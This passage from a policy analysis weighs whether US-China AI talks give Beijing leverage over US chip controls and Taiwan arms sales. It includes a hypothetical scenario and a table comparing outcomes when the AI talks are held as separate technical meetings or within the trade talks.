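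Washington has not always held back before meetings with Beijing. It tightened its chip controls shortly before both the Geneva AI talks and the Shenzhen summit, and there seems to be no clear public case of it delaying a measure to protect an AI session. This is weak evidence, since only two sessions have taken place, but for now Beijing's leverage comes from summits and trade. Tying the AI talks to either would let them benefit from that leverage without adding much to it.

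Other sceptics think the talks achieve too little to be worth protecting. Experts whom NPR interviewed before the September summit saw little chance that the presidents could end the cycle of competition and mistrust over AI. This view is hard to reconcile with the worry about leverage, because Beijing gains little by threatening to cancel meetings that Washington considers worthless. A sceptic could answer that politicians value the appearance of progress even when the talks produce none, so Washington might make real concessions to save a meeting that achieves nothing.

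The usual reply is that Washington can attend the talks without making concessions in return. Sheehan, for example, rules out bargaining over chips but favours serious technical exchanges. Sullivan argues that unofficial talks cannot replace direct contact between governments, even if that contact is modest at first. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, also wants to keep talking. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she says Washington can use talks to learn where Chinese AI is going and to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good answer to Americans who think talks are a favour to China, but it also gives Chinese delegates a good reason to say very little.

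The November chip rule suggests that the US can refuse concessions without losing talks, because Xi met Trump anyway. It is harder to stop US officials from holding back on their own to protect the talks. Bessent is involved in both the dialogue and the chip rules, so he has to weigh each new restriction against the next meeting, and outsiders will rarely learn which restrictions he decided against. As a safeguard, the White House could state publicly that it will not change the date of an arms sale or an export rule because of an AI session. Congress could then at least ask about any delay.

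### A large arms sale a month before an AI session

Suppose the White House notifies Congress of the full $14 billion package for Taiwan in spring 2027, a month before a scheduled AI session and with the trade truce still in force. Whether the session goes ahead would depend partly on how the two governments have organised the talks.

Under one design, technical agencies meet every three months to discuss how to test models, and these meetings are not connected to trade. Under the other, Bessent and He discuss AI at a round of trade talks, with a summit due a few weeks later. The table shows what would most likely happen in each case.

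| Stage | Separate technical talks | AI inside the trade talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The White House gives the AI session little thought | Beijing threatens to cancel the summit, and the White House may delay or split the sale |
| First week after the sale | Beijing protests, sanctions arms companies and stops some military contacts; it may add the AI talks | Beijing does much the same but keeps the trade talks going; the summit is in doubt |
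| Day of the session | About an even chance that Chinese experts attend | The trade round probably goes ahead, with less time for AI or none |
| If AI talks stop | They probably wait for a summit to restart them | They return with the next trade round, unless the truce has collapsed |

The even chance for the separate talks is a rough guess. Even very large arms sales have not always led Beijing to suspend talks, and it has never suspended AI talks over Taiwan. But this package would be the largest ever, and would follow a long delay that had encouraged Beijing to think it could prevent the sale. Beijing would also lose almost nothing by adding a quarterly meeting of engineers to a list of suspended talks.

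Holding the AI session within the trade talks would protect it better, because Beijing would not want to lose tariff cuts by suspending the talks. He Lifeng could still protest by agreeing to discuss only trade, and the two governments might not mention that they had dropped AI. This design also makes the example less likely, because with a summit approaching, the White House might not announce the arms sale a month before the session. Taiwan would then wait longer for its weapons so that the AI talks stay stable.

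Washington's best response would be much the same under both designs. It could confirm the session's date and agenda on the day it announced the sale, and send its delegation even if Beijing had not replied. If the Chinese side stayed away, Washington could propose the same agenda for the following month and offer nothing extra for attending. It could also keep the incident channel separate from the AI session and the trade round, with its own staff on duty, so that Beijing would have to make a second decision to close it.
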